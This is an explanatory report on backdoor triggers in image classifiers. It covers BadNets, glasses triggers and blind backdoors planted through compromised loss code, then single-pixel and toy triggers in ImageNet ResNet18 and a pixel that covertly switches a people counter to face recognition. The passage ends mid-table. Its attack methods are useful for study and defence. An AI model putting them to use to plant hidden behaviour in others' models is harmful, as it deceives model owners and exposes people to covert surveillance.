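# Single-pixel and physical-object backdoor triggers in ImageNet-scale image classifiers

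## Backdoors, triggers and the first patch attacks

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "hen" or "stop sign". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the classifier. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but gives a label the attacker chose in advance when a picture contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations to 2017.

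The best-known kind of trigger is a patch, a small block or pattern of pixels pasted into the image file. A single-pixel trigger changes the colour of just one pixel. A physical trigger is a real object in the photographed scene, such as a sticky note or a pair of glasses, so nobody has to edit the file.

### How a classifier learns

The classifiers in this report are neural networks. A network takes in a picture as a list of pixel brightness values and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for every class, and the classifier outputs the most probable one. The networks in this literature are usually convolutional, which means their early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A filter gives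 a strong signal wherever the picture matches it, for instance at an edge or a spot of colour.

Training sets the weights. The trainer collects pictures with known labels, and a loss function turns each of the network's predictions into a penalty. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If that probability is 90%, the penalty is about 0.1; if it is 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. With *f* for the network, θ for its weights, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ for the training pictures and their labels, training looks for

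θ* = the θ that minimises Σᵢ L(*f*(*x*ᵢ; θ), *y*ᵢ)

An optimiser takes a batch of pictures, computes how the loss would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss formula doesn't refer to what a picture shows, so a classifier can learn any regularity in the pixels that lowers the loss. Backdoors exploit this by relying on

 such regularities.

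Researchers have long tested large classifiers on ImageNet. The full dataset held about 14 million images in 2014, but "ImageNet" in this field usually means the subset used in an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). This subset has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 more images for validation and 100,000 for testing. Some of the classes are similar, including 120 breeds of dog. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that other papers had cited the original ImageNet paper more than 76,000 times by November 2024.

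The way ImageNet was built affects its security. Its creators collected pictures from image search engines and paid crowd workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. They encouraged workers to accept pictures with clutter or partly hidden objects. Workers would probably vote against a stop sign labeled "hen", but those instructions would give them no reason to reject a hen with a sticky note beside it.

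### The vocabulary, with an example

Suppose a company trains a classifier with ten classes on 10,000 pictures. An attacker takes 100 of them, none showing a hen, pastes a white square into the corner of each and changes their labels to "hen". The white square is the trigger and "hen" is the target class. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, is 1%. Training minimises the total penalty on the 9,900 unaltered pictures and the 100 altered ones. The network can lower the penalty on both groups by labelling pictures with the square "hen" and classifying the rest normally.

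The company then tests the model on 1,000 new pictures, 100 from each class. The model labels 915 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 91.5%. A model trained without the backdoor might have got 920 right, a difference too small to raise suspicion. The attacker then pastes the square into the 900 test pictures that do not show hens, and the model labels 891 of them "hen", an attack success rate of 99%. Guo and colleagues leave the target class out of this count because otherwise a model without a backdoor would score 9.2% just by recognising 92 of the 100 hens.

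Papers define the poisoning rate slightly differently. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the original training set, whereas Guo and colleagues divide by the total after poisoning. The choice hardly matters at 1%, but it does at the high rates used in some early experiments. For example, one altered copy for every two originals is a rate of 50% by the first definition and 33% by the second.

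### Three ways in

A backdoor attacker needs access both when the model is trained and when it is used. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. There are three routes at the training stage, and they require different kinds of access.

The attacker can alter the training data, which someone else then uses to train the model with code the attacker has not touched. The attacker has to get some pictures into the dataset and usually has to control their labels too. In clean-label poisoning, the altered pictures keep their correct labels, which is more realistic but, according to NIST, typically requires more altered pictures. The attacker does not need to know anything about the network. This attack is not possible when the data come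 from a trusted internal source, such as a company's own secured cameras.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) introduced a second method, in which the attacker alters the training code. The attacker changes the code that computes the loss so that it makes triggered copies of the images in memory during training. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model, and the stored dataset stays clean, so inspecting it would reveal nothing. Many projects build on open-source code that dozens of people update. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular code libraries, whose automated tests checked the shape of the loss output but not its values.

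The attacker can also tamper with the model itself and pass it on. This gives the most control, since the attacker runs the training or edits the weights afterwards. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and another who downloads a ready-made one. Either can measure the model's accuracy on private test pictures, but a good backdoor doesn't change that accuracy. Downloads were poorly protected at the time. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public source, which listed 39 models. They found 22 entries with no checksum (a short code for verifying that a file is the original), and one popular model whose checksum did not match its file. None of the 24 comments on that model's page mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected a forgotten update, not an attack.

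An attacker can activate a physical trigger in a deployed model by putting the object in front of the camera. A patch or single-pixel trigger requires someone to alter the image file between the camera and the classifier.

### BadNets: digits, road signs and a sticky note

NIST credits *BadNets* with the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues started with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network that classified them with 99.5% accuracy. They tried two triggers in the bottom right corner, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They copied a random share of the training pictures, added a trigger to the copies, changed their labels and retrained the network.

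The single-pixel experiments consisted of 90 separate attacks, one for every ordered pair of different digits, so that a triggered 1 would be classified as a 5, for example. The least successful attack failed on 0.09% of triggered pictures. Error on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell. A harder version trained the network to classify every triggered digit as the next digit up. It failed on 0.56% of triggered pictures, while error on clean pictures was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. The attack still worked when backdoored pictures made up only 10% of the training set. A higher share made the backdoor more reliable but slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

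These numbers are striking for one pixel, but the setup made the attack easier. Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom right corner is dark in every clean picture, so a bright pixel there never occurred by chance. When they plotted the first layer of the backdoored networks, they found filters that seemed to do nothing except detect the trigger. In some of the attacks they also had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn, which requires control of the training that someone who can only slip in pictures doesn't have.

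Gu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on road signs, using 8,612 American images that the network sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They digitally pasted one of three patches, each about the size of a sticky note, onto the lower part of a sign, and trained the network to classify a stop sign with the patch as a speed-limit sign.

| Patch | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
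|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked more than 90% of the time. Gu and colleagues report an accuracy loss of under 1% on clean images, which is true of the yellow square and the flower but not of the bomb. Most of the loss was on real speed-limit signs, the target class, where the bomb network's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. A customer who compared accuracy class by class might have noticed the drop.

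In a second version of the attack, the yellow square was meant to trigger a random wrong label, and accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. A network trained without the backdoor scored 82.0% on the same signs, so the square itself reduced accuracy slightly. In the road-sign networks, three groups of units in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present, but the first layer had no filters dedicated to it. Gu and colleagues thought the first layer lacked such filters partly because signs, and the patches on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network had to build its detector over several layers.

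The backdoor also survived partial retraining. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a Swedish network derived from a clean network reached 70.2% on the same triggered signs. When they amplified the trigger units in the American network, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, though clean accuracy also dropped, to 68.3%.

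Gu and colleagues then stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. It had trained only on digitally pasted patches, which they had scaled to the size of the sign but could not tilt to its angle. So a trigger learned from edited images could carry over to a real object. But one photograph of one sign doesn't give a success rate or show how distance, weather or a crooked note would affect the attack.

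### Glasses as a trigger

In the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested a much weaker attacker who knows neither the network nor the training set and can only add a few pictures to that set. They used a face recognition task with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The trigger was a pair of glasses, which they pasted onto other people's faces before labeling those pictures with the target person's name.

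With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned pictures were enough for an attack success rate of around 90%. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, against 97.83% for a model trained without poisoned pictures, and a different pair of glasses never triggered the backdoor. The 57 pictures were about 0.01% of the 600,000 used for training. But the average person in the dataset had some 470 pictures, so 57 more would make up roughly a tenth of that person's class.

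Chen and colleagues also tried to make the poisoned pictures harder to spot by pasting the glasses at 20% opacity in training and showing them at full opacity afterward. The attack still worked with purple sunglasses and 57 poisoned pictures. With large black-framed reading glasses, it succeeded only 7.25% of the time, perhaps because thin frames change less of the face.

Chen and colleagues bought no special equipment for their physical test. Five friends were photographed from five angles in a real pair of sunglasses and again in a real pair of reading glasses, which made 50 unedited pictures. For each pair of glasses, the researchers trained on the photographs of four friends, plus up to 180 edited images, and tested on the fifth friend. With the sunglasses, the attack succeeded on 100% of the test photographs for two of the five people after 40 poisoned pictures, but was still short of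 100% for the other three after 200. Reading glasses did worse, though the success rate reached at least 20% for every wearer after 80. Each rate comes from five photographs, so 20% means that the attack worked on one picture.

Chen and colleagues found they needed real photographs as well as edited ones in the training data, whereas the sticky note had worked with edited ones alone. The tasks, networks and objects all differed, and the sticky note was a single trial, so the two results do not strictly conflict. They left it unclear when edited photographs are enough.

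Later work has confirmed the digital part of the glasses attack. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on defences, reproduced it with 97.8% clean accuracy and 100% attack success. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports corresponding averages of 98.34% and 99.19% for single triggers, using 500 poisoned images per attack. In both papers the trigger was superimposed digitally on the poisoned faces, so neither adds to the evidence from Chen and colleagues' 50 photographs.

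### What 2017 left open

The patch became the standard against which researchers compare other triggers. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, still treat *BadNets* as the canonical example. The label covers a wide range of settings. In the papers Abad and colleagues tabulated, triggers range in size from one pixel to a quarter of the image, and poisoning rates range from 0.5% to 50%.

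Single-pixel and physical triggers both existed in 2017, but only at small scale. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and one of ten labels, while a typical ImageNet network takes 50,176 pixels and chooses among 1,000 classes. Photographs also lack the always-dark corners of MNIST images. Whether one pixel could still control the output of an ImageNet network was an open question until 2020, when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported what they called the first backdoor attacks on ImageNet.

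A proper test of physical triggers needs photographs from many different classes that all contain the same object. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found no public dataset of this kind three years after the sticky-note trigger, so the researchers had to take their own photographs.

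## The experiment that put both triggers into ImageNet models

In May 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech reported that they had trained a single-pixel trigger and a physical trigger into networks that sort pictures into all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They revised the paper until February 2021 and published it that August at the USENIX Security conference. The paper was mainly about planting backdoors through training code, and they used the two triggers to demonstrate the method. This affects how widely the results apply, because the method gave the attacker much more influence over training than a handful of poisoned pictures would.

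### An attacker who sees nothing

The attacker can change only the code that computes the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker cannot watch that code run. They assume the attacker knows that the code will train an image classifier and what kinds of network people use for that, but not which pictures the victim has or which training settings the victim will choose.

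The attack has to run entirely inside the loss function, which the training program calls once for each batch of pictures. A normal loss function returns one number, the penalty for the batch. The compromised version also computes a penalty on copies of the pictures with the trigger added and the label changed to the target class, then returns the two penalties combined into one number. The optimiser lowers whatever number it receives, so the attacker does not need to change any other part of the program.

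Merging is difficult because a blind attacker gets only one attempt and never sees the result. An attacker who controls all of training, by contrast, can try a setting, check the accuracy and try again, as Gu and colleagues did in some of their digit attacks. If the backdoor penalty has too much weight, clean accuracy drops and the victim may notice, but if it has too little, the network may never learn the trigger. The right balance depends on the data, the network and the stage of training, none of which the blind attacker knows in advance.

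### One network, two tasks

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat the backdoor as a second task that the network learns alongside its official one. Networks trained for several tasks usually have a separate output layer for each. A driving system, for example, might mark lanes with one output and pedestrians with another. A backdoored classifier uses the same output layer and list of classes for both tasks.

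Write *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, *x*\* for the same picture with the trigger and *y*\* for the target class. The attacker wants weights θ for which

*f*(*x*; θ) = *y* and *f*(*x*\*; θ) = *y*\*

The network should classify a photograph of a goose as "goose" and the same photograph with one altered pixel as "hen". These requirements are compatible because the inputs differ, but both outputs depend on the same weights. A weight change that strengthens the trigger may also raise the "hen" score for some ordinary pictures, and correcting this may weaken the trigger.

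Each task has its own loss, and the compromised code returns a weighted sum of the two:

L_main = L(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*)

L_backdoor = L(*f*(*x*\*; θ), *y*\*)

L_blind = α₁ L_main + α₂ L_backdoor, where α₁ and α₂ are at least 0 and add up to 1

Ordinary data poisoning fits the same formula. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the average penalty over the whole set is 0.99 times the average on the clean pictures plus 0.01 times the average on the altered ones, so α₁ stays at 0.99 and α₂ at 0.01 for the entire run. The blind attack can give the backdoor task a far larger share and can change that share during training. A high success rate in this experiment therefore does not show how many poisoned pictures someone would need to plant the same trigger through the data alone.

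### Choosing the weights

The code calculates α₁ and α₂ from gradients. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Each of the two tasks has its own gradient, and the two gradients may have opposite signs for the same weight, so that one task would raise the weight and the other would lower it.

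Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used an existing technique, the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm. It chooses the α₁ and α₂ that minimise

‖α₁ ∇L_main + α₂ ∇L_backdoor‖²

again with both at least 0 and a sum of 1. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient and the double bars for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In words, the code looks at every possible weighted average of the two gradients and takes the shortest.

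Suppose a network has only two weights, the gradient of the main loss is (2, 1) and the gradient of the backdoor loss is (−1, 1). Both losses would fall if the second weight went down. They disagree about the first weight, which the main task would lower and the backdoor task would raise. The weighted average is

α₁(2, 1) + α₂(−1, 1) = (2α₁ − α₂, α₁ + α₂) = (3α₁ − 1, 1)

since α₂ = 1 − α₁. Its squared length is (3α₁ − 1)² + 1, which is smallest when α₁ is 1/3 and α₂ is 2/3. The combined gradient is then (0, 1), so training leaves the disputed weight alone and lowers the other one. The table shows what a small step, 0.01 times the combined gradient, would do to each loss under this choice and under two fixed ones.

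| α₁ (main) | α₂ (backdoor) | Combined gradient | Change in main loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (1.7, 1) | −0.044 | +0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | −0.020 | −0.005 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | (0, 1) | −0.010 | −0.010 |

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the network gets better at its main task and slightly worse at the backdoor. Equal weights improve both, but the main task gains four times as much. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients lowers both losses by the same amount when its weights are strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the code puts all the weight on the shorter gradient, and the other loss falls at least as fast. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the shortest average is zero, because no small step can lower both losses at once.

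The guarantee covers only small steps on the current batch, not the final result of training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore compared automatic weights with fixed weights, and with mixing poisoned pictures into each batch, on a handwritten-digit task. The automatic weights did better. The researchers expected the largest benefit for complicated backdoors or several backdoors at once. The ImageNet backdoor gives every triggered picture the same label, which is about as simple as a backdoor can be, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have worked there too.

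### The ImageNet runs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers, on the full ImageNet competition set. They randomly chose "hen" as the target class. The model was supposed to label a picture from any of the 1,000 classes as a hen when it contained the trigger.

They tried a nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel and a toy figure as triggers. In one run they trained the network from scratch. In the others they fine-tuned an already trained network, continuing its training briefly with small adjustments, as a company might when it updates a model with new data. They used both methods only with the nine-pixel pattern.

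| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy without the backdoor | Clean accuracy with the backdoor | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine pixels | From scratch | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| Nine pixels | Fine-tuning | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
| One pixel | Fine-tuning | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Toy | Fine-tuning | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |

Backdoor accuracy here corresponds to the attack success rate. With 1,000 classes, including images that actually show hens barely changes the figure, and a network without the backdoor would score close to zero.

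Both backdoors lowered clean accuracy only slightly. The single-pixel backdoor took it from 69.1% to 68.9%, which would give a victim no reason to worry. That drop is about 100 more mistakes across the 50,000 validation images. The toy backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about 200 more mistakes. Some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with the triggers, because the 69.1% was measured before fine-tuning, and a few more rounds of training can shift accuracy by a few tenths of a point on their own.

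The success rate for one pixel is the more surprising result, because a pixel takes up 1/64 as much of a standard ImageNet input as it did of the 2017 digit images. One pixel still did as well as nine, to the nearest percentage point. Since all the rates are rounded to 99%, they can't show whether one trigger was slightly more reliable than another.

The single-pixel and toy results both come from fine-tuning. Those networks already had a full set of filters for edges, colours and textures, so training only had to connect a new signal to "hen". The network trained from scratch had also learned much of its official task before the backdoor training began, because the compromised code added the backdoor task only once the ordinary loss was low. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an ImageNet network would learn a single pixel that was present from the first batch.

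The experiment also covers only one network design, ResNet18, which is the smallest of the standard ResNets, and one target class, "hen", which was chosen at random. Neither choice looks especially favourable to the attacker. But in the road-sign experiments of 2017, clean accuracy fell mainly in the target class, and an average over 1,000 classes would hide such a drop. If the one-pixel network had mislabelled half of all real hens, its overall accuracy would have dropped by no more than 0.05 points.

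### The toy at the zoo

Training a physical trigger usually requires many photographs of the object in different scenes. A blind attacker has no photographs, only the victim's pictures as they pass through the loss function. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a toy green Android robot as the trigger, and during training their code pasted green and yellow rectangles into ordinary ImageNet pictures as a crude substitute for it. They then photographed the real toy at a zoo, where many of the animals belong to ImageNet classes, and the network labelled the pictures "hen".

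This is a harder test than the sticky note on the stop sign. The yellow square in Gu and colleagues' training pictures looked much like a yellow Post-it, since both are flat, square and of one colour. A toy robot has rounded limbs, shading and a different outline from every side, and the network had not been trained on any pictures of it. Apparently the colours and their rough arrangement were enough to trigger the backdoor.

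It is much less clear how often this worked. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write only that "we took photos in a zoo", and they give no count in the main text or the appendix. The 99% in their results most likely describes validation pictures with the rectangles pasted in, which the code can produce by the thousand. A success rate that rounds to 99% would require at least 67 photographs, and they could have taken far fewer or far more than that at the zoo. The photographs show that the backdoor can transfer from rectangles to a real toy, but they don't establish how often it does.

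The two physical tests from 2017 were also small, but both reported a numerical result. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, which appeared in the same year as the zoo test, used 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with seven objects. However, it studied face recognition, so it cannot supply the missing data for ImageNet. A fuller zoo test would photograph each animal with and without the toy, at several distances and in different light. It would also include other green and yellow objects, because a network trained on coloured rectangles might react to a tennis ball in the grass. Such reactions would make the backdoor easier to set off by accident and easier for the victim to discover.

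### Was it the first backdoor in an ImageNet model?

Several groups had put backdoors into ImageNet networks before May 2020, though with other kinds of trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present their experiments as the first backdoor attacks on ImageNet, which is wrong if taken literally.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) is the closest predecessor in method. It poisoned the training data with correctly labeled pictures of the target class. The pictures were altered too slightly for a person to notice, but the later layers of a network responded to them as if they were pictures of another class with the trigger patch on them. A network trained on these pictures would respond to the patch, although the patch appeared nowhere in the training data.

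Most of their experiments used only part of ImageNet. In one set, they trained networks to tell two classes apart, using ten random pairs such as "unicycle" and "partridge". The backdoored networks classified patched pictures of the source class correctly 43.7% of the time, compared with 98.7% for a network without the backdoor. With 20 classes, the patch caused pictures of one chosen source class to be classified as the target class 69.3% of the time. When the patch was supposed to work on every class, the rate fell to 30.7%.

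Saha and colleagues also attacked a classifier with all 1,000 classes, so one can't defend the claim by saying that nobody had attacked the full set. The patch succeeded on 36% of pictures from the source class after 400 poisoned pictures and on 63% after 1,000. These rates are well below 99%, and each attack covered only one source class, whereas the pixel and the toy were meant to work on every class. Still, the attack put a backdoor in a full ImageNet classifier seven months before the first version of the blind attack.

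Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, achieved a much higher success rate a month earlier still. They tampered with a network already in use by changing a small number of the bits that store its weights in memory. On a ResNet18 with all 1,000 classes, their trigger succeeded 99.98% of the time and left clean accuracy at 69.14%. This matches the 2020 results in both respects, but the trigger was a patch covering 11.2% of the picture, or about 5,600 pixels. Rakin and colleagues also computed the pattern from the network itself, so that it would strongly excite units connected to the target class, whereas a blind attacker has to settle on a trigger before the network exists.

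Two other works are older. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (January 2019) reported high success rates for 1,000 target classes in well-known networks trained on ImageNet. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) used a backdoor defensively, as a watermark with which a network's owner can prove that a copy was stolen. The owner trains the network to give 100 abstract images randomly chosen labels that nobody else could guess. An ImageNet ResNet18 with this watermark gave the chosen label for all 100 images. This hidden behaviour amounts to memorising those particular images, so it provides no feature that an attacker could add to a new photograph.

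By then, Liu, Lee and colleagues (*ABS*, November 2019) had also presented a method for scanning networks for backdoors and tested it on six datasets, including ImageNet.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov can still make a narrower claim. They say in their abstract that they demonstrate single-pixel and physical backdoors in ImageNet models, and none of the earlier works appears to have done either. A single pixel is much smaller than the trigger Saha and colleagues normally used, a patch of 30 by 30 pixels that covered 1.8% of the picture. When they shrank the patch to 15 by 15, or 225 pixels, the attack became much weaker, and the share of triggered pictures that their two-class networks classified correctly rose from 43.7% to 63.0%. On that evidence, one would have expected a single pixel to fail.

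The two attacks differ in more than the trigger, though. Saha and colleagues kept the patch from appearing in the training data, moved it to random places in the test pictures and in most cases retrained only the last layer of an older network. In the blind attack, the network was trained on images containing the trigger itself, labeled as the target class, throughout fine-tuning. A small trigger is evidently much easier to learn under those conditions, so we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of access by comparing the two papers.

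### A pixel that changes the task

In all the attacks so far, the trigger produces one fixed answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also showed that a trigger can make a network switch to a different task. In their first example, a network that normally read out a two-digit number gave the sum of the digits when one pattern was present and their product when another was.

The version with photographs has more serious implications. The network's official task was to count the people in a picture, with five possible answers from "1" to "5 or more", but altering a single pixel switched it to recognising faces. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose four people who each appeared in more than 100 of the photographs. When the pixel was present, four of the answers each stood for one of these people, and the fifth meant that none of them was in the picture. Anyone who didn't know this would take the answer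 for an ordinary head count.

They started from a ResNet18 that already had general visual features and trained it on about 22,400 photographs from a public collection. Counting accuracy was 87.3% without the backdoor and 86.9% with it. Accuracy at the secret task rose from 4% to 62%.

The 62% needs careful interpretation because about 98% of the training photographs show none of the four people. A network that always answered "none of them" would be right almost every time on pictures in those proportions, but it would be useless for surveillance. The most informative comparison is with the 4% of answers from an ordinary counting network that happened to match the secret labels. Against that baseline, the backdoored network clearly learned to tell the four people apart to some extent. It is still far less reliable than the "hen" backdoor, and someone who used it to track a person would make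 many mistakes.

The face backdoor reaches only 62%, against 99% for the "hen" backdoor, because its task is harder. For the "hen" backdoor, the network only has to detect the pixel and can ignore the rest of the picture. For the face backdoor, it also has to recognise a face, using the same layers that it uses for counting and only a few hundred examples of the people it has to identify. The pixel switches the network from counting to identifying people, so the accuracy of its answer depends on how well it has learned to identify them.

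This backdoor also requires more of the attacker. The compromised code can train "hen" by giving every triggered copy the same label, but to train face recognition it has to identify the person in each picture, and the official labels give only the number of people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the code could take the names from information stored with the pictures or run its own face classifier. Either way, the attacker has to know in advance that the victim's data will include pictures of the people to be recognized. The attack is still blind because the attacker never sees those pictures, but it requires a much better guess about what they contain.

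## What a single-pixel trigger is and how it reaches the output

The pixel in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's "hen" backdoor is a pixel of the array that the network receives, which is usually much smaller than the original photograph. ResNet18 takes a grid of 224 by 224 positions with three values at each, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 values in all. Each value runs from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). A single-pixel trigger consists of one position (*i*, *j*) and up to three new colour values. With *x* for the clean array, *v* for the trigger's colour and *c* for a colour channel, the triggered array *x*\* is

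*x*\*(*i*, *j*, *c*) = *v*(*c*) for each channel the trigger sets, and *x*\* = *x* everywhere else

Some researchers add a fixed amount to the pixel instead of replacing it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses a trigger that adds 75 to all three channels at one randomly chosen position, which is the same in every triggered image. The trigger changes one pixel on two datasets of small images but four on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The paper lists both versions as a "1-pixel" attack, though the four-pixel version falls outside the definition above.

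Changing one pixel of the original file has a much weaker effect than changing one pixel of the network's input. A 12-megapixel photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The usual preparation shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 by 224. Each remaining pixel blends about 137 original pixels, so turning one file pixel from black to white would shift the network's input by about 2 levels out of 255. An attacker therefore has to make the change after the shrinking step, as the compromised loss code did, or alter a whole block of pixels in the file.

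### Small in number, large in contrast

A single-pixel trigger occupies one of the picture's 50,176 positions, or 0.002%, the smallest area possible for a trigger. But the change at that position can be as large as the format allows. The table compares several triggers by four measures. The length of a change is calculated like the length of a gradient. The single-pixel and block figures assume a white trigger on a black background, which gives the largest change.

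| Trigger | Values changed | Largest change to one value | Sum of changes | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, one colour channel | 1 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| One pixel, 75 added to each channel | 3 | 75 | 225 | 130 |
| One white pixel | 3 | 255 | 765 | 442 |
| White block, 3 by 3 | 27 | 255 | 6,885 | 1,325 |
| Faint pattern over most of the picture | 124,848 | 3 | 374,544 | 1,060 |

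The white pixel changes the image less than the faint pattern does by every measure except the largest change to any single value, which is 85 times larger for the pixel. The two triggers therefore reach the output in quite different ways.

### Through the first layers of ResNet18

Software normalises the picture before the first layer. It divides each value by 255, subtracts the channel's ImageNet average and divides by the channel's standard deviation, usually 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Changing a pixel from black to white therefore raises its normalised value by 1/0.229 = 4.37 units in red, 4.46 in green and 4.44 in blue. These are large changes, since most ordinary values lie within a unit or two of zero.

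The first layer has 64 filters, each with a 7 by 7 grid of weights for every colour. A filter moves across the picture two pixels at a time and produces a grid of 112 by 112 outputs. Along each axis, a given pixel falls inside the filter's window at three or four stops, depending on whether its coordinate is even or odd. One pixel therefore affects 9, 12 or 16 outputs per filter, or fewer at the edge of the picture. It meets a different weight at each stop, and the output there changes by

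4.37 *w*(red) + 4.46 *w*(green) + 4.44 *w*(blue)

If all three weights are 0.1, the output rises by 1.3. The other 48 pixels in the window determine whether that rise is noticeable. Over a plain blue sky, the positive and negative weights of an edge filter nearly cancel out, so its output is close to zero and the rise stands out. Over grass, the surrounding pixels may produce outputs of that size on their own.

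The network then rescales each filter's outputs and sets negative values to zero. A filter that responds negatively to the pixel may pass nothing on, but some of the 64 filters are likely to respond positively.

Next, a max-pooling step takes the highest value in each 3 by 3 window, again moving two positions at a time. If the pixel produced the highest of the nine values, that value passes through unchanged, whereas averaging would have divided it by nine. If something else in the picture produced a higher value, the pixel has no effect in that window. The result is a 56 by 56 grid. A pixel away from the image's edges can affect between 4 and 9 of the grid's 3,136 positions in each channel.

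### Outweighing the rest of the picture

Sixteen more convolutional layers follow, in eight pairs. A skip connection adds the input of each pair to its output, so a peak can get past a pair of layers even if their filters do not respond to it. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared three network designs in *TrojanZoo*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, and found ResNet the easiest to attack and VGG, an older design without skip connections, the hardest. They suggest that ResNet's paired layers carry triggers forward as effectively as they carry useful features. The designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

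After the last convolution, the network has 512 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 positions. It averages the 49 values in each channel and computes a score for every class as a weighted sum of the 512 averages. Write *s* for a class's score on the clean picture, *w* for its list of weights and Δ*a* for the change that the trigger makes to the averages. A goose becomes a "hen" if "hen" also beats every other class and

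(*w*(hen) − *w*(goose)) · Δ*a* > *s*(goose) − *s*(hen)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose the clean picture scores 14 for "goose" and 6 for "hen", and the channels sensitive to the pixel each have a weight of 0.3 for "hen" and −0.1 for "goose". Raising one channel's average by one unit closes the gap of 8 by 0.4. For "hen" to score higher, the trigger must therefore raise the averages by more than 20 units in total, or slightly more than one unit in each of 20 channels. A channel that responds at only one of its 49 positions would need to rise by about 49 units there to raise its average by one.

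The middle layers therefore have to turn a peak at a few positions into a moderate response across much of the grid and many channels. Each 3 by 3 convolution can carry the signal one position further, and one position on the final grid corresponds to 32 pixels of the input. Amplifying every bright speck would lower accuracy on clean images, but a layer can subtract a constant before it sets negative values to zero, so that only an unusually sharp peak gets through.

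### One pixel against larger triggers

Pang and colleagues tested single-pixel triggers with several attack methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The trigger fully replaced the original pixel's colour. Each result is an average over ten backdoored models, each tested on 100 pictures. Clean accuracy could fall by up to five percentage points.

| Attack method | What distinguishes it | Success rate with one pixel |
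|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed trigger | 95.1% |
| TrojanNN | Pattern computed to excite chosen units | 98.1% |
| Reflection Backdoor | Pattern made from the reflection of another image | 77.7% |
| Targeted Backdoor | Random position for each training picture | 98.0% |
| Latent Backdoor | Internal features trained to match the target class | 100.0% |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | Internal features trained to resemble those of clean pictures | 90.0% |

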